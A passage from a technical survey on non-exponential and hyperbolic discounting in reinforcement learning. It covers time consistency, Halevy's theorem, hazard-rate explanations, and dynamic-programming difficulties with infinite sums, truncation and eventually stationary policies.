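The first two columns of numbers must match in a delay-only kernel, and the product must match D(0,2) in a multiplicative one. The last three kernels all have the schedule 1/(1+t) at date 0, so asking the agent about its preferences at that date could not distinguish them. At date 1, the agent values exercising at 4, −1 and −6 under these three kernels, respectively.

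The sliding window of three dates and quasi-hyperbolic discounting by delay belong in the third row with the hyperbolic agent. An agent whose contract expires on a fixed date belongs with the survival kernel.

In the last row, k rises with the evaluation date, from 1 at date 0 to 2 at date 1. Ko and Huh treat kernels of the form 1/(1+k(τ)(t−τ)), with k changing over time, as failing both tests, but there is an exception. If k(τ) falls along the path k/(1+kτ), then

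1/(1 + k(t−τ)/(1+kτ)) = (1+kτ)/(1+kt),

which is the survival kernel again. An agent can thus discount hyperbolically from every evaluation date and still be consistent, provided that it becomes more patient at exactly the right speed.

A multiplicative kernel that is not delay-only still has a Bellman equation, and the agent only needs to keep track of the date. Without the multiplicative property, the best plan depends on the date from which it is evaluated, and more computation cannot remove this dependence. Ko and Huh state in their summary that losing either property breaks standard dynamic programming, but they acknowledge later in the paper that the two losses have very different consequences.

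### Halevy's theorem

Economists often test for inconsistency by asking people at a single date about near and distant rewards. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows what such a test leaves out. He defines three properties of a person's preferences between dated payments:

- Stationarity concerns one evaluation date. Moving both payments earlier or later by the same amount does not change which one the person prefers.
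- Time invariance compares evaluation dates. The person ranks payments by their delays in the same way at every date, whatever the calendar shows.
- Time consistency also compares evaluation dates, but holds the dates of the payments fixed. The person ranks the same two payments in the same way as time passes.

Halevy proved that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose a person at week 0 is indifferent between 100 dollars in week 4 and 105 dollars in week 5. If their preferences are time invariant, then in week 4 they are indifferent between 100 dollars in week 8 and 105 dollars in week 9, since the delays are the same. If their preferences are also stationary, we can move both payments four weeks earlier, so in week 4 they are indifferent between 100 dollars immediately and 105 dollars in week 5. These are the original payments, and the person still ranks them as they did in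 week 0, as consistency requires.

Suppose instead that the person is consistent and time invariant. By consistency, they are still indifferent in week 4, when the payments are zero and one week away. By invariance, they were also indifferent in week 0 between 100 dollars at once and 105 dollars a week later. They therefore made the same trade-off in week 0 for near and distant payments, which is stationarity. The remaining case is similar.

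For discount kernels, time invariance means that the kernel depends only on the delay, and consistency means that it is multiplicative. Stationarity means that the schedule at each evaluation date is exponential, though the discount factor may differ between dates. An agent who uses a factor of 0.95 today and 0.6 tomorrow has stationary preferences on both days but is inconsistent. An exponential schedule at date 0 therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, and a hyperbolic one doesn't rule it out.

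The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. In one of his examples, a person's preferences violate stationarity, but the person and their future self agree about whether to have wine on day 10. Schwarz points out that consistency implies stationarity in Halevy's theorem only when time invariance is also assumed.

Halevy tested all three properties on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. In week 0 the students chose between 100 dollars at once and amounts from 99 to 110 dollars a week later. They also chose between 100 dollars in week 4 and the same range of amounts in week 5. In week 4 they faced the choice between weeks 4 and 5 again. The theorem rules out having exactly two of the properties, so each student must have all three, one or none. The 117 students in the main experiment divided as follows:

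| Properties | Students |
|---|---|
| Stationary, time invariant and time consistent | 41 |
| Time consistent only | 15 |
| Stationary only | 25 |
| Time invariant only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

An experiment run only in week 0 would have shown only whether each student's preferences were stationary. Using stationarity as a test of consistency would have misclassified 40 of the 117 students. The standard hyperbolic discounter discounts by delay and is most impatient about immediate rewards. Such a person would belong among the 12 students whose preferences satisfied only time invariance, but just 3 of those 12 were more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones.

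We should treat the exact shares with some caution. Halevy's strict count treats a one-dollar difference as a real change of preference. Ignoring differences of that size raises the share of consistent students from 48 to 60 per cent. Some students may also have changed their choices because they were short of cash that week, which is weak evidence of how they discount pleasures.

### A tempting argument that hyperbolic agents are consistent

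The rewriting in the previous section seems to imply that hyperbolic agents must be time consistent. We can move any discount schedule, including a hyperbolic one, into rewards on states that include time. The result is an ordinary agent with a constant discount factor, and ordinary agents are time consistent.

The premises are true, but they show only that the rewritten agent, whose kernel is (1+τ)/(1+t), is consistent. The argument substitutes one schedule for the whole kernel, since the rewriting does not use the weights that a person who discounts by delay would apply at date 1.

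We can test this by rewriting the person's preferences again at date 1. With γ = 1/2, the rewriting from date 0 turned the effort and the benefit into rewards of −16 and 40. At date 1 the person's weights are 1 and 1/2, and the same procedure gives −16 and 30. The person therefore corresponds to a different ordinary agent at each date, with a different reward for the benefit.

A cleverer choice of rewards would not help. Take any rewards on states that include time, and any positive constant γ. "Buy, then exercise" and "buy, then go home" begin with the same step. Their values at date 0 therefore differ by γ times the difference between exercising and going home at date 1. If exercising looks better from date 0, it must also look better from date 1. The person ranks the two options in opposite ways at the two dates, so no such rewards can represent both rankings. Rewards that also depended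 on the evaluation date could represent both, but they would amount to a new agent at every date. (Finding rewards that match only what the person does is an easier task.)

If "hyperbolic discounting" means only the shape of the schedule at one date, the original argument correctly shows that some hyperbolic discounters are consistent. Dasgupta and Maskin found two usages in the literature in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005). Some researchers use the term for greater patience in choices between more distant rewards, and others use it for a change of mind about the same rewards as they draw closer.

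### Hyperbolic discounting from an unknown risk

A consistent agent might also have a hyperbolic schedule because it is uncertain about the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a reward disappears, given that it has survived so far. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) treats discount weights as survival probabilities under this uncertainty. If the agent instead knows that the rate is a constant λ, the reward survives to date t with probability e^(−λt), and the agent discounts exponentially.

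Now suppose that the rate is constant but the agent doesn't know it. Let the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). This distribution makes low rates the most likely but does not exclude high ones. The expected probability of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

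The hyperbolic schedule is thus an average of exponential schedules. It falls steeply at first because of the high rates, and later depends mainly on the low rates, since a reward with a high hazard rate has probably disappeared by then.

Suppose that the reward survives to date τ. By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the old density by the probability of surviving this long, e^(−λτ). The new density is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k+τ)), which is again exponential, with the lower mean k/(1+kτ). Seen from date τ, the probability of surviving until t is therefore

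1/(1 + k(t−τ)/(1+kτ)) = (1+kτ)/(1+kt).

This equals D(0,t)/D(0,τ), so the kernel is multiplicative. The mean hazard rate also falls along the same path that made a hyperbolic agent with a changing k consistent.

In the gym example with k = 1, the agent at date 0 expects a hazard rate of 1 per step. If nothing has gone wrong by date 1, it expects a rate of 1/2, gives the benefit a weight of 2/3 and values exercising at −16 + 20 = 4, so it goes to the gym as planned. An agent that did not update would still expect a rate of 1, give the benefit a weight of 1/2 and stay at home, just like a person who discounts by delay.

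*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* uses a wider family of beliefs about the hazard rate, the gamma distributions. With parameters α₀ and β₀, the expected probability of surviving to time t is (1+t/β₀)^(−α₀), and the mean hazard rate after surviving to t is α₀/(β₀+t). Sozou's exponential beliefs are the case where α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 1/k. The paper introduces its model with the finding that people are more willing to wait an extra day for a reward a year from now than for one today, and the model reproduces this pattern. But its agent divides each survival probability by the probability of surviving until now, so it never changes its mind about two rewards merely because they have come closer.

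In 1999 Omar Azfar extended Sozou's model to an agent that also discounts rewards at a constant rate simply because they come later. This agent is still consistent, because the product of two multiplicative kernels is multiplicative. Halevy proved a more general result in 2005. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule and its pure time preference depends only on delay, it is consistent exactly when that preference is exponential, however the hazard rate changes over time. A consistent agent's overall discount rate at date t is then ρ + r(t), where ρ is the constant rate of pure time preference and r(t) is the hazard rate. The agent is more patient about distant rewards exactly when r(t) falls.

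One objection is that the human risk of dying rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people may not know how frail they are, so each year they survive is evidence that they are more robust than they feared. If this evidence outweighs the effects of ageing, the risk they expect will fall. He also has in mind broken promises and other ways a reward can fail to arrive, where the risk may well be highest at the start.

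### Can an unknown risk explain changes of mind?

The people in the earlier example would wait an extra day for 110 dollars instead of 100 dollars in a month's time, but not today. With k = 0.2 per day, Sozou's model accounts for both preferences if people state them on the same day. If they then wait 30 days and the offer still stands, the hazard rate they expect falls from 0.2 to about 0.03 per day. The 110 dollars due the next day is then worth about 107 dollars to them, so they continue to wait. The model therefore doesn't explain why people would change their minds after 30 days and take the 100 dollars.

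Dasgupta and Maskin make this criticism with an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. As 1 April approaches, they are inclined to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model "predicts just the opposite". By late March, the chore has not disappeared, so people expect a lower hazard rate than they did in February. They should therefore discount the future less and be even more determined to finish on 1 April.

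Dasgupta and Maskin are right that the model can't produce the delay, but it doesn't make people more determined either. To compare the two dates, a person needs to know how likely the chore is to disappear between 1 April and 15 April, given that it is still there on 1 April. They could already estimate this in February, and the chore's survival until late March doesn't change the estimate. In the kernel, D(0,τ) divides the weights of both dates, so it cancels out when they are compared. Dasgupta and Maskin reach the same conclusion for a known hazard rate that declines over time. A known rate of k/(1+kt) gives the same survival probabilities as Sozou's unknown rate, so it must also lead to the same choices.

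Extra evidence of survival would make people more patient. Suppose that two rewards, due at dates 2 and 3, can disappear independently at the same unknown rate, with k = 1. At date 0, the later reward has 3/4 of the weight of the earlier one. If both are still available at date 1, the agent has seen two survivals instead of one, and the ratio rises to 4/5. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a shift in this direction, which is opposite to the observed reversals.

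One defence of explanations based on risk is that there may be fewer reversals to explain than economists assumed. Halevy wrote in 2005 that every experiment he knew of on this kind of impatience took place at a single point in time. In his own later experiment, the 15 students who were consistent but not stationary fit a model with changing risk. Some may have doubted at first that the experimenter would pay, and others may have expected to miss more classes towards the end of term. About half of the 15 were more patient about the distant payments and about half were less patient, so a falling hazard rate can account for only some of them. Changing risk does not explain the 61 inconsistent students.

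Another defence is that people may fail to update on how long a promise has already lasted. Someone who judges every promise as if it were new will reverse their preferences as a delay-only discounter does. This defence keeps the explanation but loses much of its appeal, which was that hyperbolic discounting might be a rational response to risk.

Whether an agent keeps to its plan also depends on what it is uncertain about. In 2001, Martin Weitzman used similar mathematics for a discount rate that is constant but unknown, and Halevy credits Azfar with observing that this version leads to inconsistent choices. When a reward survives, the agent learns something about its hazard rate but nothing about the right discount rate. If the agent averages the same exponentials in the same proportions at every date, it gets the schedule 1/(1+kt) afresh each time, and its kernel is delay-only. Its choices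 are then inconsistent, even though the same average produced a consistent agent in Sozou's model.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain reversals by a different kind of uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird choosing between a bush of raspberries and a more distant bush of blackberries, which are more nutritious but likely to ripen later. Either fruit might ripen early. As time passes and neither has ripened, the chance of an early meal shrinks. This lowers the expected value of the blackberries more, because more of that value depended on their ripening early.

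Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due to ripen at date 5, and the blackberries are worth 12.5 and due at date 10. The hazard rate is known to be 0.1, and each kind of fruit has a 0.08 chance per unit of time of ripening early. At date 0, the blackberries are worth about 7.2 and the raspberries about 6.8, so the bird waits by the blackberries. Just before date 5, if neither has ripened, the raspberries are worth almost 10 and the blackberries about 9.1, so the bird switches. It could have planned this switch from the start and would gain nothing by preventing it.

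Such a bird is still consistent, so Dasgupta and Maskin need a further step to explain why some animals and people restrict their own later choices. They suggest that evolution shaped the urge to switch for typical situations, in which rewards may come early, and that the urge persists where the timing is fixed. In experiments of this kind, pigeons chose between a small, early portion of food and a larger, later one, and could change their choice before the food arrived. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to switch. Few pigeons used the key often in the early rounds. Those that later used it regularly were mostly birds that had often switched to the smaller portion.

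## How many time-indexed states are needed, and when the sum is infinite

If an agent evaluates everything from date 0, adding the date to the state turns it into an ordinary agent with a constant discount factor. When the problem has no end date, this creates infinitely many copies of each original state, one for every date. Some discount schedules need only one or two of these copies, but the hyperbolic schedule needs all of them. This schedule also causes problems for the infinite sum, the Bellman equation and the rescaled rewards.

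### Dates that can share a state

The agent's best plan at date t depends on the weights of the remaining dates relative to date t. A reward u steps ahead has relative weight D(t+u)/D(t). The remaining schedule at date t is the list of these ratios for u = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If two dates have the same remaining schedule, a plan that is best in state s at one date is also best in s at the other, so one copy of s is enough for both.

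If the remaining schedules at two dates differ, then in some environment the best action also differs between those dates. Suppose the schedule is 1/(1+t) and an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.5 at the next step. It should take the 1 at date 0, when the later reward is worth 0.75, and wait at date 9, when the later reward is worth about 1.36.

| Schedule, judged from date 0 | Remaining schedule at date t | Number of distinct schedules |
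|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γᵘ | 1 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1, βδ, βδ², … at date 0, then δᵘ | 2 |
| Fixed end date H | Full weight for H−t dates, then 0 | H, plus one for "finished" |
| Exponential, with double weight on every sixth date | Depends on the remainder when t is divided by 6 | 6 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+κu), where κ = k/(1+kt) | Infinitely many |

The quasi-hyperbolic agent only needs to know whether it is taking its first step, because the factor β cancels when it compares later dates. For the hyperbolic agent, κ falls at every step, so no value repeats.

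As long as the weights are positive, the one-step discount factors γₜ, γₜ₊₁, γₜ₊₂, … determine the remaining schedule at date t. If two dates s < t have the same remaining schedule, the factors from s onwards must repeat every t−s steps. So a finite clock is enough exactly when the one-step factors eventually become periodic, possibly with period 1.

In the rescaled-reward version, merging dates also requires a suitable γ. For quasi-hyperbolic weights and γ = δ, the multiplier D(t)/γᵗ is 1 at date 0 and β at every later date, so two reward functions suffice. With any other γ, the multiplier keeps changing, even though the agent's choices after date 0 do not depend on the date.

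### When the total is infinite

The hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, so a reward of 1 at every date and a reward of 2 at every date both have infinite value. Comparing their totals therefore does not show that the second is better. The rewriting does not solve this problem, because it leaves every total unchanged.

Lattimore and Hutter handle discount weights with an infinite sum by allowing only environments in which, under every policy, the expected discounted value of the rewards after date t tends to zero as t grows. This condition always holds when the weights have a finite sum and the rewards are bounded. For hyperbolic weights, it rules out environments that keep giving high rewards forever.

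They argue from this condition that an optimal policy exists if there are finitely many actions and observations. Two policies that agree until a late date should have nearly the same value, so value is a continuous function of the policy. The set of policies is compact, and a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum.

However, the condition as stated applies to each policy separately, which is too weak. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) describes a similar problem, in which an agent that doesn't discount can claim a single reward, worth (k−1)/k if claimed at date k. An agent with a known lifespan waits until its last step. An agent that lives forever always does better by waiting one more step, but if it always waits, it gets nothing.

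In a hyperbolic version, the agent can wait until any date n from 1 onwards and then collect a reward of 1 on each date from n to 2n − 1. With the schedule 1/(1+t), these rewards are worth 0.5 for n = 1, 0.58 for n = 2 and 0.67 for n = 10. The value rises towards ln 2, or about 0.69, without reaching it, so no policy is optimal. Yet every policy meets the condition, because its rewards either stop or never start. The proof needs a stronger condition, that after some date the remaining value is small under all policies at once.

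Lattimore and Hutter warn that without their condition there may not even be an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best possible. This can happen in the example if the rewards last for n² dates instead of n, because the value is then about ln(n+1), which has no upper limit.

The difficulty does not arise in episodic problems where every episode ends by a fixed date, as in the gym example. The stronger condition also holds if each step has at least a fixed probability p > 0 of ending the episode, whatever the agent does, because the chance of still collecting rewards at date t is at most (1−p)ᵗ. The condition can fail if the agent can postpone the end indefinitely.

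Another remedy is to change the schedule. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising 1+kt to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and keeps much of the hyperbolic shape.

### When updates stop shrinking errors

A standard way to solve the Bellman equation is to guess the values and update them repeatedly using the equation. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, 44 updates reduce an error of up to 100 to less than 1. Each update is a contraction, so the equation has a single bounded solution and the values converge to it.

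With date-indexed values, n updates multiply the possible error at date t by γₜγₜ₊₁…γₜ₊ₙ₋₁, which equals D(t+n)/D(t). For the schedule 1/(1+t), this is (1+t)/(1+t+n). Reducing the possible error to 1 per cent of its original size takes 99 updates at date 0, 990 at date 9 and 9,900 at date 99, and no fixed number of updates is enough for every date.

A finite sum does not prevent this. For (1+t)⁻², the corresponding numbers are 9, 90 and 900. Yeh (2024) extends dynamic programming to discount factors that depend on the state and action, under a sufficient condition called "eventual discounting". But grouping the hyperbolic steps into blocks does not restore a uniform contraction, because the factor over a block of any fixed length still approaches 1 at late dates.

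The Bellman equation can also have false solutions. If the values V*ₜ(s) satisfy the date-indexed equation, so do V*ₜ(s) + c/D(t) for any constant c, because

γₜ · c/D(t+1) = c/D(t).

With exponential discounting, the extra term grows exponentially, so we can exclude it by requiring bounded values. This doesn't work for (1+t)⁻², because the true values may also grow without limit as t increases. Instead, we require D(t)V*ₜ(s) to tend to zero uniformly across the states, which means that the distant future has almost no value at date 0. The false solutions fail this test because D(t) times the extra term is always c.

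### When the rescaled rewards grow

The rescaled-reward version has a constant discount factor, so its updates are a contraction if its rewards are bounded. For the schedule D(t) = 1/(1+t) and γ = 0.9, the rewards are unbounded because the multiplier D(t)/γᵗ grows without limit. It is 0.26 at date 10, 3.8 at date 50, 373 at date 100 and about 7 million at date 200.

For γ < 1, a larger γ delays the growth of the rewards but does not stop it, because 1/(1+t) eventually falls more slowly than γ^t. With γ = 1, the rewards stay bounded, but the agent no longer discounts and the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction.

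Carmon calls a schedule exponentially bounded if its weights never exceed Kβᵗ for some constant K and some β below 1. Setting γ = β then keeps the multiplier at or below K. If the original rewards are also bounded, the standard theorems apply, and some deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the date is optimal. Neither 1/(1+t) nor (1+t)⁻² is exponentially bounded, so this argument covers neither. But the sum for (1+t)⁻² is finite, so an optimal policy still exists by the continuity argument.

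### Cutting off the future

A practical response to all three problems is to ignore rewards from some date N onwards. Suppose every reward lies between m and M. Let σ be a policy that is best over dates 0 to N−1 and acts arbitrarily afterwards.

No policy can beat σ over the first N dates. After that, a better policy gains at most M−m at each date t, and this gain has weight D(t). The total loss is therefore at most

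(M−m) · [D(N) + D(N+1) + D(N+2) + …],

which is the reward range times the discarded weight. Carmon proves a similar bound for exponentially bounded schedules, which he describes as a proof "by brute force".

| Schedule | Steps until the discarded weight is 0.01 | Steps until it is 1% of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵗ | 66 | 44 |
| (1+t)⁻² | 100 | 61 |
| (1+t)^(−1.1) | about 10³⁰ | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
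| 1/(1+t) | never | never |

The third row shows how many steps are needed with a schedule that is similar to the hyperbolic one but has a finite sum. At a billion steps a second, 10³⁰ steps would take about 30 trillion years. So even when the sum is finite, an agent may still be unable to ignore the distant future within any usable number of steps.

The bound covers the worst environment, so the actual loss may be much smaller. If we cut off the hyperbolic gym problem just before the benefit at date 2, the agent goes home and forgoes a plan worth 1. The bound is about 15.3, because the rewards range from −16 to 30 and the discarded date has weight 1/3.

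Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that always looks N steps ahead instead of stopping at a fixed date. They infer from their bound on nearly consistent kernels that this agent loses little if the original kernel is consistent and N is large enough.

### Capping the discount factor

We can discount the distant future faster, instead of dropping it, by capping every one-step discount factor at some number below 1. With a cap of 0.99, the schedule 1/(1+t) keeps its original weights up to date 99, and after that the weights fall by 1 per cent per step.

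This fixes all three problems. The total weight becomes about 6.2, each update shrinks errors by at least 1 per cent, and the rescaled rewards stay bounded with γ = 0.99. The agent needs only 99 remaining schedules, because the remaining schedule is the same at every date from 98 onwards.

The earlier bound still applies if we replace the discarded weight with the missing weight, which is the sum of the differences between the original and capped weights. For (1+t)⁻², a cap of 0.99 first takes effect at date 198. The missing weight is about 0.0025, compared with 0.005 if we drop everything from that date on.

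For hyperbolic weights, the cap leaves out an infinite total weight. At date 999, for example, the true weight is 0.001, but the capped weight is only about one millionth. A capped agent can therefore miss an unlimited amount of hyperbolic value if rewards keep arriving. The approximation is reasonable only if little reward is available after the cap takes effect.

Moghimi and colleagues use a similar idea for agents that care about risk. Their approximate policy follows the original discounting and risk preferences up to a planning horizon, then switches to a stationary policy that maximises expected reward with exponential discounting. They prove a bound on the loss under regularity assumptions.

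### Policies that become stationary

Even a schedule with infinitely many distinct remaining schedules may lead to a policy that stops changing. Consider equal weights on two exponentials:

D(t) = (0.9ᵗ + 0.99ᵗ)/2.

The one-step factor starts at 0.945 and rises towards 0.99 without repeating a value. At date 0, each exponential supplies half the weight. By date 50, the slower-decaying one supplies 99 per cent of the weight, so the agent discounts almost as if it had a constant factor of 0.99.

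Suppose that on every even date the agent chooses between 1 immediately and 1.03 at the next date. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 it would always take the 1, and with 0.99 it would always wait. With the mixture, the agent does best by taking the 1 up to date 12 and waiting from date 14 onwards. This policy is worth about 28.14, compared with 28.06 for always waiting and 27.76 for always taking the 1. Randomising with the same probability at every offer gives a value between 27.76 and 28.06.

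Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, studied sums of discounted rewards in which each part has its own discount factor. They showed that, even with finitely many states and actions, there may be some ε for which no stationary policy is ε-optimal. The offers above are a small example, since every stationary policy falls short of the optimum by at least 0.08. They also proved that finite problems have an optimal policy that becomes stationary after finitely many steps, and gave an algorithm for finding one.

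The algorithm starts with the part of the objective that has the largest discount factor. It finds the smallest loss that a single wrong action can cause in this part alone, and compares it with the most that future actions could add to the other parts. The possible gain shrinks relative to the loss because the other parts' weights fall faster. Once the gain is smaller than the loss, every optimal policy must choose actions that are best for the part with the largest factor.

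In the example, taking the 1 instead of waiting costs the 0.99 part 0.0197, before we apply the equal weights. Choices from an even date onwards can change the value of the 0.9 part by at most about 0.384. We therefore need the first date n at which

(0.9/0.99)ⁿ · 0.384 < 0.0197,

which is date 32. The calculation guarantees that the agent waits at every offer from then on, although the actual switch comes at date 14.

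If several actions are equally good for the largest factor, the algorithm compares only those actions using the next largest. It repeats this until no ties or no factors remain. It then works backwards from the switching date to find the earlier actions.

A fast-decaying reward can influence choices permanently when the slower-decaying parts of the options' values are tied. In Carmon's example, an agent can stay put and receive 6 on every step, or spend one step without reward moving to a place that gives 8 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.75, both options are worth 24. With a factor of 0.25, staying is worth 8 and moving about 2.7, so an agent that weights the two factors equally prefers to stay. Carmon then adds a second reward of 100 per step at the new place, with weights 0.25ᵗ. These weights are smaller than those of the original mixture at every date after 0, but the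 agent now prefers to move, however late it is. The 0.75 parts are still tied, so the 0.25 parts determine the choice, and the new reward is the largest of them.

This example refuted a conjecture that the schedule with the larger weights always dominates in the long run. To find the long-run policy, we have to split each schedule into its exponentials and compare those.

Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, extended the theory to infinite sums of exponentials. They call a schedule exponentially representable if

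D(t) = c₁β₁ᵗ + c₂β₂ᵗ + c₃β₃ᵗ + …,

where the factors β₁, β₂, β₃, … are positive and strictly decreasing, β₁ is below 1, and the sum converges absolutely from some date onwards. For any finite problem with such a schedule, they proved that some optimal policy is stationary from a finite date. The journal version appeared as *Markov decision processes with exponentially representable discounting* (2009).

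With infinitely many discount factors, the tie-breaking procedure might never end. Carmon's earlier version excluded problems in which two different stationary policies have the same value for every discount factor. Carmon and Shwartz removed this restriction by showing that, in a problem with S states, two stationary policies with equal values at 2S−1 different discount factors have equal values at every discount factor. If policies are still tied after that many rounds, the choice between them therefore doesn't matter.

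One example is the schedule (e^(bᵗ) − 1)/(e − 1), where b is between 0 and 1. With b = 0.9, the one-step discount factor starts at about 0.85 and rises towards 0.9. The agent becomes more patient as the delay grows, as in models of human preferences, and still has an optimal policy that becomes stationary.

The hyperbolic schedule is not exponentially representable. Every exponentially representable schedule approaches a constant multiple of βᵗ for some β below 1, because the term with the largest discount factor eventually dominates. The hyperbolic schedule decays like a power of t, so it never does this. Sozou's derivation also writes the hyperbolic schedule as an average of exponentials, but the average includes hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. The corresponding discount factors are arbitrarily close to 1, so there is no largest factor that eventually dominates.

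In a particular hyperbolic problem, the agent's rule can also stop changing with the date. For example, suppose an agent with the schedule 1/(1+t) faces a single offer of 1 now or 1.03 at the next date. It takes the 1 if the offer comes before date 33, and it waits for the 1.03 if the offer comes at any date from 33 on.

Even a schedule that falls at every step can produce a policy that never becomes stationary. Carmon and Shwartz give the example of weights of βᵗ, doubled on every sixth date. From its home state, an agent can choose a short loop, which gives a reward of 3 immediately and returns after two steps, or a long loop, which gives 4 immediately and returns after four. For β = 0.45, Carmon calculates that always choosing the short loop is worth 6.79 and always choosing the long one 8.17. Alternating the two, starting with the long loop at date 0, is worth 8.19. The agent can follow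 this rule forever with a clock that counts to six. A finite clock and an eventually stationary policy are therefore different simplifications, and a schedule may allow one without the other.

*Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extends the result for finitely many factors to problems with constraints, such as a limit on a separately discounted cost. If any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy becomes stationary and deterministic after finitely many steps. Before then it may have to randomise, but the number of constraints limits how many extra actions randomising adds.

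### Discounting and long-run averages

If the infinite totals do not distinguish between policies, we can compare their totals up to date N. Suppose one policy has a long-run average reward of a and another has a lower average of b. Under the schedule 1/(1+t), the first policy's lead grows roughly like (a−b) ln N, so it becomes arbitrarily large regardless of the early rewards.

A hyperbolic agent that ranks policies in this way prefers a higher long-run average reward to any immediate reward. For example, one policy gives 10 more reward at date 0, and the other gives a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 at every later date. The second policy eventually has the higher discounted total, but only after more than 10⁴³ dates. For any realistic end date, the agent should choose the first policy.

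Ranking by averages also has drawbacks. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz survey objectives that add a long-run average to a discounted total. Such objectives may have no optimal policy, but in several of the surveyed results an ε-optimal policy follows one rule until some date and then switches to a rule that is best for the average.

Hutter compares discounted value with long-run average reward for discount schedules whose weights never increase and have a finite sum. He divides the discounted value from date k onwards by the total weight that remains, so that a constant reward of 1 always has value 1. For any bounded sequence of rewards, if this normalised value has a limit as k grows and the long-run average reward also exists, the two are equal.

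Whether both exist depends on how far ahead the schedule looks. Hutter defines the effective horizon at date k as the number of steps it takes for the remaining weight to fall to half or less. With dates starting at 1, three schedules behave as follows:

| Weight at date k | Effective horizon at date k |
|---|---|
| 0.9ᵏ | 7 steps |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k steps |
| 1/(k ln²k) | roughly k² steps |

With a short horizon, the normalised value may never settle at the long-run average reward. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, that average is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value keeps switching between about 0.53 and 0.47, because each reward has more weight than the one after it. With the discount function 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows over time and the value converges to 1/2.

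If the horizon grows very fast, the discounted value can converge even when the average reward does not. For example, if rewards alternate between runs of ones and runs of zeros, each run twice as long as the last, the average reward keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3 and has no limit. Under the discount 1/(k ln²k), the horizon covers more and more runs, so the discounted value converges to 1/2. Roughly, Hutter proved that convergence of the average reward implies convergence of the discounted value if the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, and that the converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to k.

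Power schedules, with weights k^(−α) and α above 1, lie on the boundary, so each limit exists exactly when the other does. Hutter favours them partly because the designer does not have to choose a fixed time scale. He also compares their growing horizon to that of people, who he thinks rarely plan more than about k years ahead at age k. The horizon depends heavily on α. The agent looks about k steps ahead when α = 2 and about 1,023k steps ahead when α = 1.1.

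## When the date is not enough information

A discount schedule D(t) gives every reward at date t the same weight, whatever happened earlier. Under other objectives, two histories of equal length can lead to the same state and still require different weights, or even different actions. The agent can still judge everything from date 0 and keep to its plan, but it has to remember more than the date.

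### Discount factors that depend on the transition

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the constant γ with a factor γ(s,a,s′) between 0 and 1 for each transition. The weight of a reward is the product of all the factors on the way to it:

G = r₀ + γ(s₀,a₀,s₁)r₁ + γ(s₀,a₀,s₁)γ(s₁,a₁,s₂)r₂ + …

As with factors that depend on the date, we can take the first factor out of the later terms. What remains is the same formula started from s₁, so the Bellman equation still works on the original states, this time without a date:

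V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ(s,a,s′)V*(s′)]

Suppose that two paths lead to the same hut. The safe path gives no reward and has a factor of 0.9. The risky path gives 3 at once and has a factor of 0.5. On either path the agent arrives at date 1 and chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 4, which ends the episode. The hut is worth 10, so the safe path is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the risky path 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. The four possible plans have these values:

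| | Take 10 at the hut | Take 4 at the hut |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 9 | 3.6 |
| Risky path | 8 | 5 |

No constant γ can reproduce this ranking with rewards that depend only on the state, action and date. Under a constant γ, taking the 10 would add the same amount to both plans in the first column. To match the ranking there, the safe path itself would need a higher reward than the risky path, but to match the second column it would need a lower one.

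Adding the product of past factors to the state solves this. The product, m, starts at 1 and is multiplied by γ(s,a,s′) after each step. The augmented reward is then (m/γᵗ) · R(s,a,s′). With γ = 0.9, the rewards at the hut are still 10 and 4 after the safe path, but about 5.56 and 2.22 after the risky one. The risky path followed by the larger reward is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5.56 ≈ 8, which is the correct value. If the factors depend only on the date, m equals D(t), and the augmented reward is the same as in the date-only rewriting.

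The extra variable m makes the problem larger. With the two factors 0.9 and 0.5, m can take t+1 different values after t steps. An agent that uses the Bellman equation with variable factors avoids this growth. Letting the process end after each transition with probability 1−γ(s,a,s′) also avoids it and requires only one extra state, but the returns then agree only on average.

White wanted to describe a task without altering the environment. One of her examples is a row of three states where every step gives a reward of −1, and moving right from the last state completes the task and returns the agent to the first. A discount factor of 0 on that transition ends the episode there. Attaching the factor to a state instead doesn't work. If arriving in the last state has a factor of 0, the agent ignores the −1 for the final step. If arriving in the first state has a factor of 0, the agent can end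 the episode by moving left into it, without completing the task.

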